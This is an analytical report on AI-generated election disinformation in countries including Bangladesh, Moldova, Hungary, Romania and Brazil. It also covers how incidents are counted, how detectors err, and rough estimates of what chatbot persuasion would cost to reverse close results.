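Around Bangladesh's election on 7 January 2024, videos in Bengali circulated on Facebook in which two independent candidates for parliament, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, seemed to announce that they were withdrawing. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, identified the videos as deepfakes. It is unclear who made them or how many people saw them before voting. Nigar won her seat and Begum lost hers, but it is hard to judge the videos' effect from these results because neither constituency had reliable polling to compare them with.

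Other AI content had come from known supporters of the government. In December 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that pro-government outlets and influencers in Bangladesh were promoting disinformation made with cheap commercial tools, one of which cost $24 a month. In one video, an AI-generated newsreader attacked the United States. In another, an opposition politician seemed to waver in his support for the people of Gaza, a damaging position in a mostly Muslim country.

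Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, and Bangladesh had about 119 million registered voters, so neither the language nor the electorate was small. The main opposition party boycotted the election, so the overall winner was never in doubt. A deepfake could still have mattered in a single constituency, where an independent faced another candidate and a few thousand votes could decide the seat.

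A similar fake appeared in English three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. The video seemed to show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing, and Meta removed it. Demény and colleagues note that Connolly's support was 44% in a poll published just before the vote and 40% in another a day later, but if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes, a large enough lead that she would have won even if the fake had swayed voters.

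### Romania's annulled election

The public evidence of interference in Romania's 2024 presidential election concerns coordinated accounts and paid promotion much more than AI-made content, though the election often appears in lists of AI interference. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed well behind the leaders, came first with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned runoff.

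Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. They also describe one user who paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had reported spending nothing on his campaign. Separately, influencers followed instructions to describe an ideal president in Romanian without naming anyone, and accounts in the comments supplied Georgescu's name.

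Real influencers spoke in their own voices, so none of this required a deepfake. The deception concerned who paid them and how popular the candidate was. The operators may have used language models to vary the comments, but the declassified documents don't show that they did. The court criticised the undeclared funding and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but its decision doesn't identify any AI-made item that misled voters. It may have been referring partly to the software that chooses which videos TikTok users see.

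It is also unclear how much of the promotion was foreign. The documents compare the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but don't trace the money to Russia. Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate, had paid for the influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

The documents became public ten days after the vote. TikTok denied that it had treated Georgescu more favourably than other candidates, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company on 17 December. Researchers have not established how many of Georgescu's 2.1 million votes resulted from the promotion. Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu on the ballot, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

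### Moldova in 2024 and 2025

The evidence of foreign involvement is stronger in Moldova, where campaigns run in Romanian and Russian. In March 2024, the Associated Press reported that the country's pro-European president, Maia Sandu, was a frequent target of deepfakes. One that circulated shortly before local elections appeared to show her endorsing a pro-Russian party and announcing her resignation. She won re-election that November, and voters narrowly approved the goal of joining the EU. The authorities were less concerned about deepfakes than about vote-buying by a network linked to Ilan Șor, a fugitive businessman with ties to Russia.

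ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, studied Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. It found that the parties' official online campaigns mostly discussed policy. A much larger unofficial campaign ran alongside them, in which networks of new accounts often used unlabelled deepfakes, paid commenters and automated accounts. One deepfake contained a false claim that the price of gas would halve in September. Most of the deceptive posts attacked the governing party (PAS), the EU or NATO.

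For a BBC investigation published a week before the vote, an undercover reporter joined one such network, whose organisers paid Moldovans to post against PAS. They told members to use ChatGPT to help write posts, but not so much that the posts would stop seeming organic. The local recruits could presumably correct any awkward Romanian, and their accounts belonged to real people.

Promo-LEX, a Moldovan election-monitoring group, found another network that posted AI-generated material on TikTok. According to Moldpres' *Promo-LEX warns about networks of fake accounts manipulating votes on TikTok*, the network started with 25 core accounts and added almost 500 more, and its hashtag got 1.3 million views in 72 hours. That is a lot for a country of about 2.4 million people, but views can include repeat viewings, people abroad and fake accounts watching one another's videos.

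Moldovan authorities and journalists traced the wider operation to Russia and to Șor's network, an attribution that ODIHR considers credible. The operation involved illegal funding, vote-buying and cyberattacks as well as online disinformation. Police have found payment schemes with more than 138,000 accounts and transactions since the 2024 election. These payments could have influenced voters even if the deepfakes did not.

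The response was strongest against the money. Police carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people, and many of the people the observers spoke to thought this had worked. The authorities also sent platforms about 1,000 takedown requests, but the platforms didn't act on most of them. Civil society groups reported over 12,500 posts, accounts and networks, and the platforms acted on fewer than half, usually late. Moldovan officials told ODIHR that their small market put them in a weak position to negotiate with the companies.

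TikTok gave the fullest account of its moderation in Moldova. Moldova Live's *TikTok in Moldova takes stock* reports that between July and election day the company deleted over 134,000 fake accounts and more than 9,300 pieces of content that broke its rules on civic integrity, misinformation or AI-generated material. TikTok didn't say how many of the 9,300 were made with AI. Meta, Google and Telegram published no comparable figures for Moldova.

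Corrections were patchy too. The election commission refuted several false claims on its website, but government departments rarely used their own sites or social media to answer specific stories. When a rumour linked routine military call-up papers to the war in Ukraine, officials denied it to journalists, but the defence ministry's website had little or nothing about it. Some opposition politicians complained that the government was using the fight against disinformation to label them a threat to peace.

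PAS won just over half of the vote and kept its majority. It might have won by more without the operation, so its win doesn't prove that the operation failed. The deepfakes, the payments and the police raids also all happened at once, so we can't tell from the result what effect any one of them had.

### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary is the clearest case of a government using synthetic content against its opponents. Before the election of 12 April 2026, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, faced its first serious challenger in 16 years, Péter Magyar of the Tisza party. Fidesz and its allies produced a stream of AI videos in Hungarian, mostly to claim that Tisza would raise taxes, cut pensions and send Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. Demény and colleagues, most of them at the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, recorded who posted the main videos and how often people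 played them.

| What the video showed | Who posted it | When | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon-style attack on Tisza | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 28 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" with harmful gifts | National Resistance Movement | December 2025 | 17 million |
| Magyar dragging a young man into the army | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 10 million |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | National Resistance Movement | October 2025 | 7.4 million |
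| The head of the European Commission phoning Magyar with orders | Orbán, then the National Resistance Movement | February 2026 | 5.5 million |
| A soldier's execution while his daughter waits at home | Fidesz | February 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Magyar seeming to announce pension cuts | Orbán's campaign chief | October 2025 | 0.5 million |

One founder of the National Resistance Movement, a campaign group, stood for parliament on the Fidesz list. The group's cartoon, which nobody could mistake for real footage, had 56 times as many plays as the deceptive clip of Magyar talking about pensions. Paid promotion probably explains much of the difference, since the group ran six adverts for the cartoon, each of which reached 600,000 to a million users.

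The number of plays is much higher than the number of people who watched. Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so 28 million plays is more than three for each of them. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, and its adverts reached at least 1.9 million different users, so there could have been up to nine plays per person.

The opposition used AI less. Ellenszél, an outlet linked to the small Democratic Coalition party, published six realistic AI videos. The party wanted to end voting rights for Hungarians living abroad. In the videos, invented Hungarians in neighbouring countries announce that they will vote for Orbán, and each scene ends in mocking laughter. Each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 plays.

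Most of the government side's AI content was easy to recognise. Orbán's caption for the phone-call video said it was the work of AI for now but could become reality after the election, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that both this video and the execution scene carried a note saying they were AI-generated, but EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes the same videos as unlabelled. The two accounts might differ because a note in a caption is easily lost when somebody else posts the video.

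Ordinary editing could deceive people more effectively than AI. EDMO gives the example of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a Tisza politician who had said that Hungary was not in a situation where it should bring back conscription. Fidesz's youth wing cut off the start of his sentence, so he seemed to call for conscription. A government pamphlet for pensioners repeated the quotation, and the National Resistance Movement inserted the real but misleading clip into its AI video of Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi seizing a young man.

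AI-written text also reached people who don't use social media. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that pro-government media circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" with absurd promises, such as an extra tax on pets. A court ruled that the claims were false, but every household still received a tabloid newspaper about them.

No correction came fast enough to stop a video before large numbers of people saw it. Magyar announced a criminal complaint about the pension clip the day after it appeared. The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz exposed misleading edits but decided not to check videos that were obviously artificial. The election commission received 62 complaints about social media posts, 14 of them about one AI video. Hungary's media regulator expected people to complain to the platform first, and reported accepting no complaints during the campaign.

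Meta banned political advertising in the EU from 6 October 2025, but its filters often missed AI videos, perhaps because many looked like fiction. It classified the Santa Claus adverts as political only after they had run. Advertisers whose videos Meta stopped could submit them again. The ban still had some effect. Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87% of Hungarian political advertising on Meta and Google in the first nine months of 2025, and Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* concludes that the loopholes didn't make up for what they lost through the ban.

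### Whether the Hungarian videos changed minds

Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 36.3%. In a survey of 1,000 adults about three weeks earlier, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Of those, 37% said they had at some point believed a video was real and later learned it wasn't. That is about 27% of all respondents (0.73 × 0.37 ≈ 0.27), not counting anyone who never discovered the mistake.

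Among Tisza supporters, 88% reported seeing AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. The videos may have reached more Tisza supporters, who tend to be younger. Fidesz supporters may also have been less likely to recognise the videos as AI, or less willing to admit that their side used them.

Political Capital argues that the videos reinforced the loyalty of Fidesz voters without winning many new ones. Ninety percent of respondents in the survey considered the political use of such videos entirely unacceptable. In another survey it cites, the share of Hungarians who considered war an immediate danger fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, even though Fidesz was spreading its war videos. Among Fidesz supporters, 78% still believed that Ukraine and Western countries were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of all Hungarians rejected the claim.

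The falling fear of war is stronger evidence than the disapproval, because it concerns the belief the videos promoted. People can dislike a campaign method and still be affected by it. Neither finding shows how Fidesz would have done without the videos, which may have kept some supporters from leaving or driven some away.

Many other things were working against Fidesz, including living standards, corruption and a challenger whom voters considered more competent than Orbán. Magyar also warned his supporters about the attacks he expected. The researchers who see the gap between the polls and the result in Slovakia as a sign that a deepfake worked also see the Hungarian result as a sign that AI videos had reached their limit. An election result alone can't establish either conclusion.

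### Brazil's 2026 election

Brazil has more than 150 million voters, and its language, Portuguese, has over 200 million speakers. In the October 2026 presidential election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president, in a runoff. *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) reports that Flávio Bolsonaro's supporters used AI both to promote him and to attack Lula's party.

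The best-known example was "Dona Maria", an AI-generated elderly Black woman who complained about the Workers' Party in short videos. A Bolsonaro supporter had created her, and by April she had 730,000 followers on Instagram and 261,100 on TikTok. Her TikTok profile described her as AI-generated, but also as the voice of the Brazilian people. A researcher told Panamerican Dispatch that her creator had chosen her age, race and manner so that working-class Brazilians would identify with her.

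Hungary's AI videos mostly put real politicians into invented scenes, but Dona Maria was an invented voter, so no real person could deny saying what she said. A fact-checker could test her claims about corruption, but not the impression that a woman like her supported Bolsonaro.

The Workers' Party asked Brazil's electoral court to suspend the accounts. The court didn't order this, but TikTok and Instagram removed the accounts anyway. The creator immediately opened new ones. Shortly before the runoff, Panamerican Dispatch found only two small TikTok accounts still reposting the videos, so the removals seem to have worked eventually, several months after Dona Maria became famous.

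Another image spread less than two weeks before the runoff. Eduarda Campopiano, a newly elected far-right state legislator, posted a picture of a Black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo after a Workers' Party demonstration. The graffiti in the picture was real, but AI had added the cleaner. The post had 2 million views and no label, although the court's rules required one. The rules provided for fines of about $1,000 to $6,000, which might not deter a politician who can reach that many people.

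Two million views is about 1.3 for every 100 Brazilian voters. The Hungarian execution video had fewer views, but about 19 for every 100 voters. The comparison is rough because platforms count views differently, but a video with the same number of views reaches a much larger share of a small electorate.

There is no good evidence that any of this content changed votes in Brazil. Platform faults can also affect what voters see, without anyone faking content. After the first round, Meta acknowledged that "technical issues" had limited the reach of Lula's campaign on Facebook and Instagram.

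EU DisinfoLab reports that AI videos and fake polls also targeted candidates across the political spectrum in Spain, another country with a large electorate and a widely spoken language, before the election of 29 November 2026. But the largest theme was an older one, unfounded claims of electoral fraud, which made up a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked.

### Foreign operations and domestic campaigns

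In these cases, most of the AI content with a known author came from domestic politicians and their supporters. The most direct comparison comes from Hungary, where researchers followed both domestic and foreign content in the same campaign. EDMO examined three false stories that other investigators had linked to a Russian group, Storm-1516. Two of them, which accused a priest of paedophilia and a Tisza politician of recruiting Hungarians for the war in Ukraine, reached about 100,000 Facebook users through advertising but never entered the mainstream media. Another Russian-linked network posted videos with the logos of reputable news organisations, but the videos were in English and attracted little attention in Hungary.

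Fidesz and its allies, meanwhile, had tens of millions of plays, the government's mailing lists, friendly broadcasters and a prime minister whose posts journalists had to cover. Foreign operators can now generate Hungarian text, but they can't easily reach an audience of that size. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, a university project, cites experts who estimate that 90% or more of the campaign's disinformation was domestic. That estimate includes disinformation made without AI.

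Some networks don't fit clearly into either group. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous accounts that posted hundreds of AI videos, some with talking animals that criticised Magyar. According to ODIHR, TikTok reported in February 2026 that it had removed two networks of false accounts. One, with 107 accounts operated from Hungary, attacked Tisza, and the other, with 45 accounts operated from Ukraine, attacked targets including Orbán. A network's location doesn't show who paid for it, and TikTok didn't say how much of the content was AI-made.

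Moldova is the main exception to the pattern of domestically organised campaigns, but the foreign organisers there still relied on local people. Moldova's small advertising market, large Russian-speaking audience and recent history of Russian-funded parties made recruiting locals easier than it would be in Hungary or Brazil.

The record probably understates foreign activity somewhat, because foreign operators try to hide their identity and are harder to identify than a party that posts a video under its own name. Some of the most harmful fakes, including the Slovak recording, have no known author. The safest conclusion is that domestic actors dominate the content that researchers can attribute. They also dominate the largest audiences measured in Hungary, where researchers would probably have noticed a covert foreign video with 28 million plays.

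### Open and useful campaign uses

Campaigns also use AI to reach voters a candidate couldn't otherwise address. In December 2023, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave a speech in Hindi in Varanasi to an audience that included many Tamil speakers. They could listen through earphones to a live Tamil version from Bhashini, the Indian government's translation system. Modi told them about the system from the stage, so they knew the Tamil was a translation.

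The same month, supporters of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. His party labelled the audio as AI-generated and said that he had approved the Urdu text from prison. The technology let Khan campaign when the authorities had prevented him from appearing, but it also made his cloned voice familiar. Shortly before the election in February 2024, a fake recording circulated in which he seemed to call for a boycott, and supporters who had accepted the earlier speech had to decide whether he had authorised this one.

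Translation could be particularly useful in a country where a candidate speaks only the majority language. A Moldovan politician could answer questions in Gagauz, a Turkic language of the country's south, or a Maltese politician could address migrants who have become citizens in their own languages. But the candidate couldn't tell whether the software had translated a promise about pensions correctly. A campaign would need a fluent speaker to check each speech, especially in the languages that AI handles worst. If the software also clones the candidate's voice, listeners may believe she speaks their language unless she tells them otherwise.

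Krekó and colleagues distinguish everyday uses of AI from deepfakes that make an opponent appear to say things they never said, without their consent. They suggest that the intention to deceive is often the crucial difference. In the Hungarian campaign, Orbán disclosed that the phone call was artificial but still used it to suggest that Magyar would take orders from Brussels. A viewer could know that the call was invented and still come to believe the accusation.

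### What the cases share

In most of these campaigns, getting the content in front of voters took more effort than making it. Fidesz's allies bought adverts, Georgescu's promoters paid influencers, and the organisers in Moldova recruited people and created fake accounts. The Slovak forger needed less promotion because the clip made a sensational accusation while journalists had to be quiet. Clumsy language, which long helped investigators recognise foreign propaganda, doesn't seem to have stopped any of the main operations, as most had native speakers to write or check the material.

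The cases differ most in how much pressure a country could put on the platforms. TikTok and Instagram deleted Dona Maria's popular accounts without a court order, while Moldova's government sent a thousand requests, most of them without result. Brazil has far more users than Moldova and a court that has confronted technology companies before. Hungary, as an EU member, could invoke stronger rules than Moldova, but its authorities had little reason to challenge videos that helped the government.

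In Hungary, researchers also have an unusual chance to measure an effect on real votes. Two Facebook pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", aimed 473 adverts with AI war scenes only at one constituency near Budapest, where the justice minister was standing. Four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each in a constituency with about 76,000 voters. Researchers could compare the change in the Fidesz vote there since 2022 with the change in similar constituencies nearby. They would have to allow for the redrawing of constituency boundaries in 2024, the minister's own popularity and the other misleading adverts that ran there. But if dozens of viewings per household changed many people's votes, some effect should be visible in the official results.

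## Are smaller democracies easier to sway?

Fewer votes usually separate the winner from the loser in a small electorate, so a campaign has to persuade fewer people to change the result, though each voter is no easier to persuade or reach. Moldova's October 2024 referendum on joining the EU was decided by about 10,500 votes, so a campaign that changed the minds of 5,300 voters could have reversed it. Hungary is also fairly small, but the winning margin in its 2026 election was far too wide for any plausible chatbot campaign to close. Other kinds of exposure, such as having few journalists or a hostile neighbour, vary so much between small countries that size is a poor guide to them.

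### Counts of election deepfakes

Judging by news reports, the main targets are large countries. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, searched the news and found 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries since 2020, according to Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*. The United States accounted for 87 of them, or 37%. Dividing the incidents by population turns the ranking almost upside down:

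| Country | Incidents | Population (millions) | Incidents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Malta | 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Slovakia | 5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Moldova | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Taiwan | 13 | 23 | 0.6 |
| United States | 87 | 340 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 69 | 0.1 |
| Poland | 2 | 37 | 0.05 |
| India | 19 | 1,450 | 0.01 |

Neither ranking measures exposure well. Malta's high rate per head comes from a single incident, and Estonia and Iceland have a rate of zero because they have no incidents on record. A forger makes one video whether 300,000 people vote or 150 million, so any small country with at least one incident will have a high rate.

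Comparing incidents per election would be fairer, but the result depends on what researchers count. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) covers 151 elections in 2023 and 2024, counting each EU country's European Parliament vote separately. It found 60 campaigns of AI-made disinformation, or 0.4 per election, and 26% of the elections had at least one. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from an international panel of researchers, found 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or 4.3 per country, and 80% of the countries had at least one. The Canadian agency looked only for hostile activity, whereas IPIE included every reported political use of generative AI, and candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents it found.

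The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 36 deepfakes for the American election of 2024 and four for the British election that year. The United States had only about five times as many voters, so its count is also higher per voter. But American elections attract far more reporters and are covered by news outlets around the world, so deepfakes about them may be more likely to be noticed.

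Surfshark's *Global map* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's count, found no steady relationship between population and incidents during elections outside the ten most populous countries. Two of the countries ranked 11th to 20th by population had such incidents, compared with five of those ranked 21st to 30th. The edition excluded countries with fewer than a million people, so it couldn't have detected a problem in Malta or Iceland.

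A count based on news reports can miss a lot. Surfshark's 2026 tally includes 16 European countries but not Hungary, where AI videos from Orbán's party and its allies were played tens of millions of times that year. Surfshark may have left them out because most were obviously artificial, but the clip of Magyar seeming to announce pension cuts was clearly a deepfake. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) describes a local study that found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026, while Surfshark has recorded only 52 to 74 incidents a year worldwide since 2024.

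Language is part of the reason. The editors of another tracker told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that they couldn't do the work without journalists who speak the local language and know the context. Many deepfakes also start in WhatsApp groups, according to the German Marshall Fund, and outside researchers won't see them there unless a member passes them on.

Platforms' data-access rules also make small countries harder to study. *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) reports that Meta's research library shows only pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. In Bulgaria's 2026 election, this excluded 291 posts with more than 12 million views in total. A page with 15,000 followers could reach about 2.6% of Malta's population but only 0.004% of that of the United States, so the threshold hides much more influential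 pages in Malta.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sampling posts and measuring what share is synthetic. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* found that 5.86% of election-related images were deepfakes, most of them harmless or unrelated to politics. Harmful ones received 0.12% of all views on X. The same method in Estonia would give a figure that could be compared with Canada's, provided the detector worked equally well in both countries.

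### AI-written text in fact-checked posts

AI-written text is harder to count than AI-generated video because it rarely looks fake. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on a multilingual collection of social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as AI-written only if one detector classified it as AI-written with complete certainty and the other did not rule that out. They flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from the first months of 2024.

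Some of the flagged posts are false alarms, since 0.93% of posts were flagged in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers argue that at least 93% of flagged posts are flagged correctly, but they measured this on test collections in which AI wrote at least half the texts, a far higher share than among real posts. If all the posts flagged in 2021 were false alarms and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, false alarms would make up about two-fifths of the posts flagged in 2024.

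The detectors also miss a lot. On a test set of social media posts, they caught only 50% of the AI-written ones. Correcting for both errors gives a share of

(2.15% − 0.93%) / (50% − 0.93%) ≈ 2.5%

for early 2024. The two errors nearly cancel out, so the published figure may be about right even though many of the individual posts behind it are wrong. It also includes posts that somebody wrote and then had AI translate or polish. The collection ends in March 2024, and the share has very likely grown since.

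Among languages with at least 1,000 posts, the rate of posts detected as AI-written was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). That doesn't show that propagandists favour those languages, because detectors make different errors in different languages. The researchers had to disregard one detector's highest-confidence results in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it wrongly flagged more than a tenth of human texts. Fact-checkers also choose viral or suspicious posts, so the collection isn't a sample of what voters read and can't show whether speakers of smaller languages see more AI-written propaganda.

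### How many conversations would reverse a result?

Some rough arithmetic shows what size does and doesn't change. Suppose one side wins by M votes. A chatbot talks with voters chosen at random, and a share e of them switch from the winning side to the losing one. A share r of those switches lasts until polling day. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes, so reversing the result takes about

(M ÷ 2) ÷ (e × r)

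conversations. The two closest recent examples in this part of Europe are Moldova's referendum and Poland's presidential runoff of June 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Moldova's Constitutional Court upholds results of referendum on European integration* gives 749,719 votes for and 739,155 against. In Poland, according to the Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza, the national electoral commission, Nawrocki received 10,606,877 votes and Trzaskowski 10,237,286.

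An effect of 8 percentage points is close to the difference Lin and colleagues measured between two opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland. In their American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. A single chatbot might have an effect of 3 or 4 points, so the table includes both effect sizes.

| | Moldova, 2024 | Poland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes | 1,488,874 | 20,844,163 |
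| Margin in votes | 10,564 | 369,591 |
| Margin as a share of votes | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Switches needed | 5,282 | 184,796 |
| Conversations, 8-point effect | 198,000 (13% of votes) | 6.9 million (33%) |
| Conversations, 3-point effect | 528,000 (35% of votes) | 18.5 million (89%) |

Poland needs 35 times as many conversations as Moldova. It had 14 times as many votes, and its margin was 2.5 times as wide in percentage terms. Dividing the formula by the number of votes separates the two causes. If m is the margin as a share of the vote, the share of voters who have to talk with the chatbot is

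m ÷ (2 × e × r).

A campaign has to reach the same share of voters in a small country as in a large one if the results are equally close. If Moldova's margin had been 1.8%, reversing it would have taken about 495,000 conversations, or a third of all voters, the same share as in Poland.

Even if the chatbot had one conversation with every voter, the gap between the sides would move by at most 2 × e × r, which is 5.3 points with the larger effect and 2 points with the smaller one. The gap in Hungary's party-list vote was 19.5 points.

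If all the conversations took place just before the vote and their effect didn't fade, swaying the result in Moldova would take only 66,000 conversations, assuming the larger effect. The operator would have only a day or two to hold them, though. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot could also cancel out much of the effect. And because the operator wouldn't know the final margin in advance, it would have to aim for many more switches than turned out to be necessary.

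The weakest assumption is that effects measured in paid surveys carry over to real voters. The assumption about how effects fade has some further support. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Americans could be persuaded to support lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, so a little over a third of the effect remained. On a broader index of three questions, more than half remained.

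### The price of a persuaded voter

The same study estimated what persuasion costs once a campaign has to find its own audience. The researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a bot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, each of which used about $0.05 of computing, so a conversation cost $3.68. If it shifts lasting support by 5 percentage points, a persuaded voter costs

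$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that conventional video adverts cost $100 per persuaded voter.

That ranking depends on assuming that adverts lose far more of their effect outside a survey than chatbots do. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people barely watch. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for adverts but assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. With the median answer, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, their cost per persuaded voter would rise to between $340 and $530.

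Newer chatbots compare more favourably with adverts. The 2025 cost study found that chatbots and adverts persuaded about equally well, but in the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points and an advert by an estimated 5.9.

At $3.68 a conversation, the 198,000 conversations for Moldova would cost about $730,000 and the 6.9 million for Poland about $25 million. With the 3-point effect, the totals are $1.9 million and $68 million. These are American prices, and adverts in Moldova are probably cheaper. A rich individual could afford either Moldovan total, and the smaller one is about twice what one TikTok user paid to promote Georgescu in Romania.

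A bigger obstacle than money is that few people who see an advert go on to talk to the chatbot. The Meta advert that offered $1 was seen by 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to everybody who voted in Moldova's referendum would produce about 13,000 conversations and 350 lasting switches, 7% of the number needed. In Poland, it would produce 4,900 switches, less than 3% of the number needed. A small country is cheaper to cover with adverts, but in both countries a campaign would run out of voters to reach long before it had switched enough of them.

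Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator who controlled a chatbot people already used for advice wouldn't have to recruit anyone. Such an operator could reach 13% of Moldovans or 33% of Poles without buying adverts, and the difference in cost between the two countries would largely disappear.

### Attackers' costs and motives

Foreign operators have another reason to consider small countries because they can reuse existing networks. Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (2026) found that accounts which had boosted political posts during Dutch elections later used the same method to boost pro-Orbán and pro-Russian posts in Hungary. Once a network exists, adding a country costs little beyond translation, which AI has made nearly free.

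Cesarini describes a hoax about Magyar's private life that spread in 13 languages, including Slovenian and Croatian, within weeks of his taking office. In Cyprus, a set of fabricated corruption and abuse allegations did not spread beyond the island. Stories about internationally known figures and the EU crossed borders, while those about a country's own institutions tended to stay within it. A foreign network can therefore spread general hostility to Brussels in a small country with relatively little effort, but it still needs local knowledge to make up a convincing lie about a local minister.

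A small population is also easier to saturate. BROD's *Defending the Vote* (2026), a briefing from a Bulgarian and Romanian monitoring group, counted over 340 million impressions for influence operations before Bulgaria's April 2026 election. Bulgaria has about 6.4 million people, so that is more than 50 impressions per person, though repeat views and fake accounts can inflate such counts. According to Cesarini, AI-made content played only a minor part in that campaign.

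A foreign power's interest in swaying a small country's voters depends on what that country's government can decide. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so a friendly government in Malta could block them as effectively as one in Germany, and Malta's voters would be far cheaper to reach. Moldova's choice between Russia and the EU has drawn a costly foreign influence operation. But many small countries aren't facing a decision that matters to a foreign power. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that Russia and Iran give even Canada's elections a lower priority than American or British ones, and would probably put little effort into influencing Canada's.

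Two counts of who makes the content differ on how large a role foreign actors play. The Canadian agency linked 32% of the AI activity it found to Russia, China or Iran and 17% to domestic actors, and couldn't attribute 49%. IPIE attributed 20% of its incidents to foreign actors and 25% to candidates and parties, and 46% had no known source. The Canadian agency looks for foreign threats, which may explain part of the difference. In both counts, the unknown share is large enough to change whether the foreign or domestic share is bigger.

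### Newsrooms, trust and personal ties

If a country has few newsrooms, losing one funder can weaken most of them at once. Transitions, a magazine that covers Central and Eastern Europe, reports that many independent outlets and civil society groups in Hungary and Bulgaria relied on a few foreign donors, and that USAID was a crucial one. A larger or richer market has more advertisers and subscribers to fall back on.

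Small countries also tend to have little influence over technology companies, as Moldovan officials found in 2025. In Malta in May 2026, Facebook took down the page of a news outlet owned by the opposition Nationalist Party after a wave of coordinated complaints, and restored it after somebody contacted Meta directly. Google labelled hundreds of election adverts from the governing Labour Party's media company as arts, entertainment or travel, which hid them from anyone searching for political adverts. Cesarini found that platforms also acted mostly after problems had occurred in Hungary and Bulgaria, so a country several times Malta's size may not get much better service.

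People in a small country are more likely to know a candidate, or someone who does, and can check a local rumour for themselves. But close ties can also spread the rumour, since people are more likely to believe a message forwarded by a cousin than one from a stranger.

Trust in institutions could matter more than personal ties. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites Namibia, which has about three million people. In a 2024 survey, 74% of Namibians reported high trust in the election authorities and 75% believed that journalists could report without government interference. An election commission that most people trust can end a false story with one announcement. But the survey measured attitudes before a false story had tested that trust, so it shows only that the conditions for resilience exist.

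Cesarini's comparison of four European elections in spring 2026 puts some of these arguments side by side. Two took place in very small countries.

| Country | Population (millions) | AI-made content | Main sources of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 9.5 | Extensive | The governing party's networks, reinforced by Russian operations |
| Bulgaria | 6.4 | Minor | Pro-Kremlin networks |
| Cyprus | 1.0 | Some synthetic audio, but mostly ordinary editing | Domestic partisans, and separately some Chinese-funded influencers |
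| Malta | 0.6 | Many mocking images and videos | Domestic parties and their supporters |

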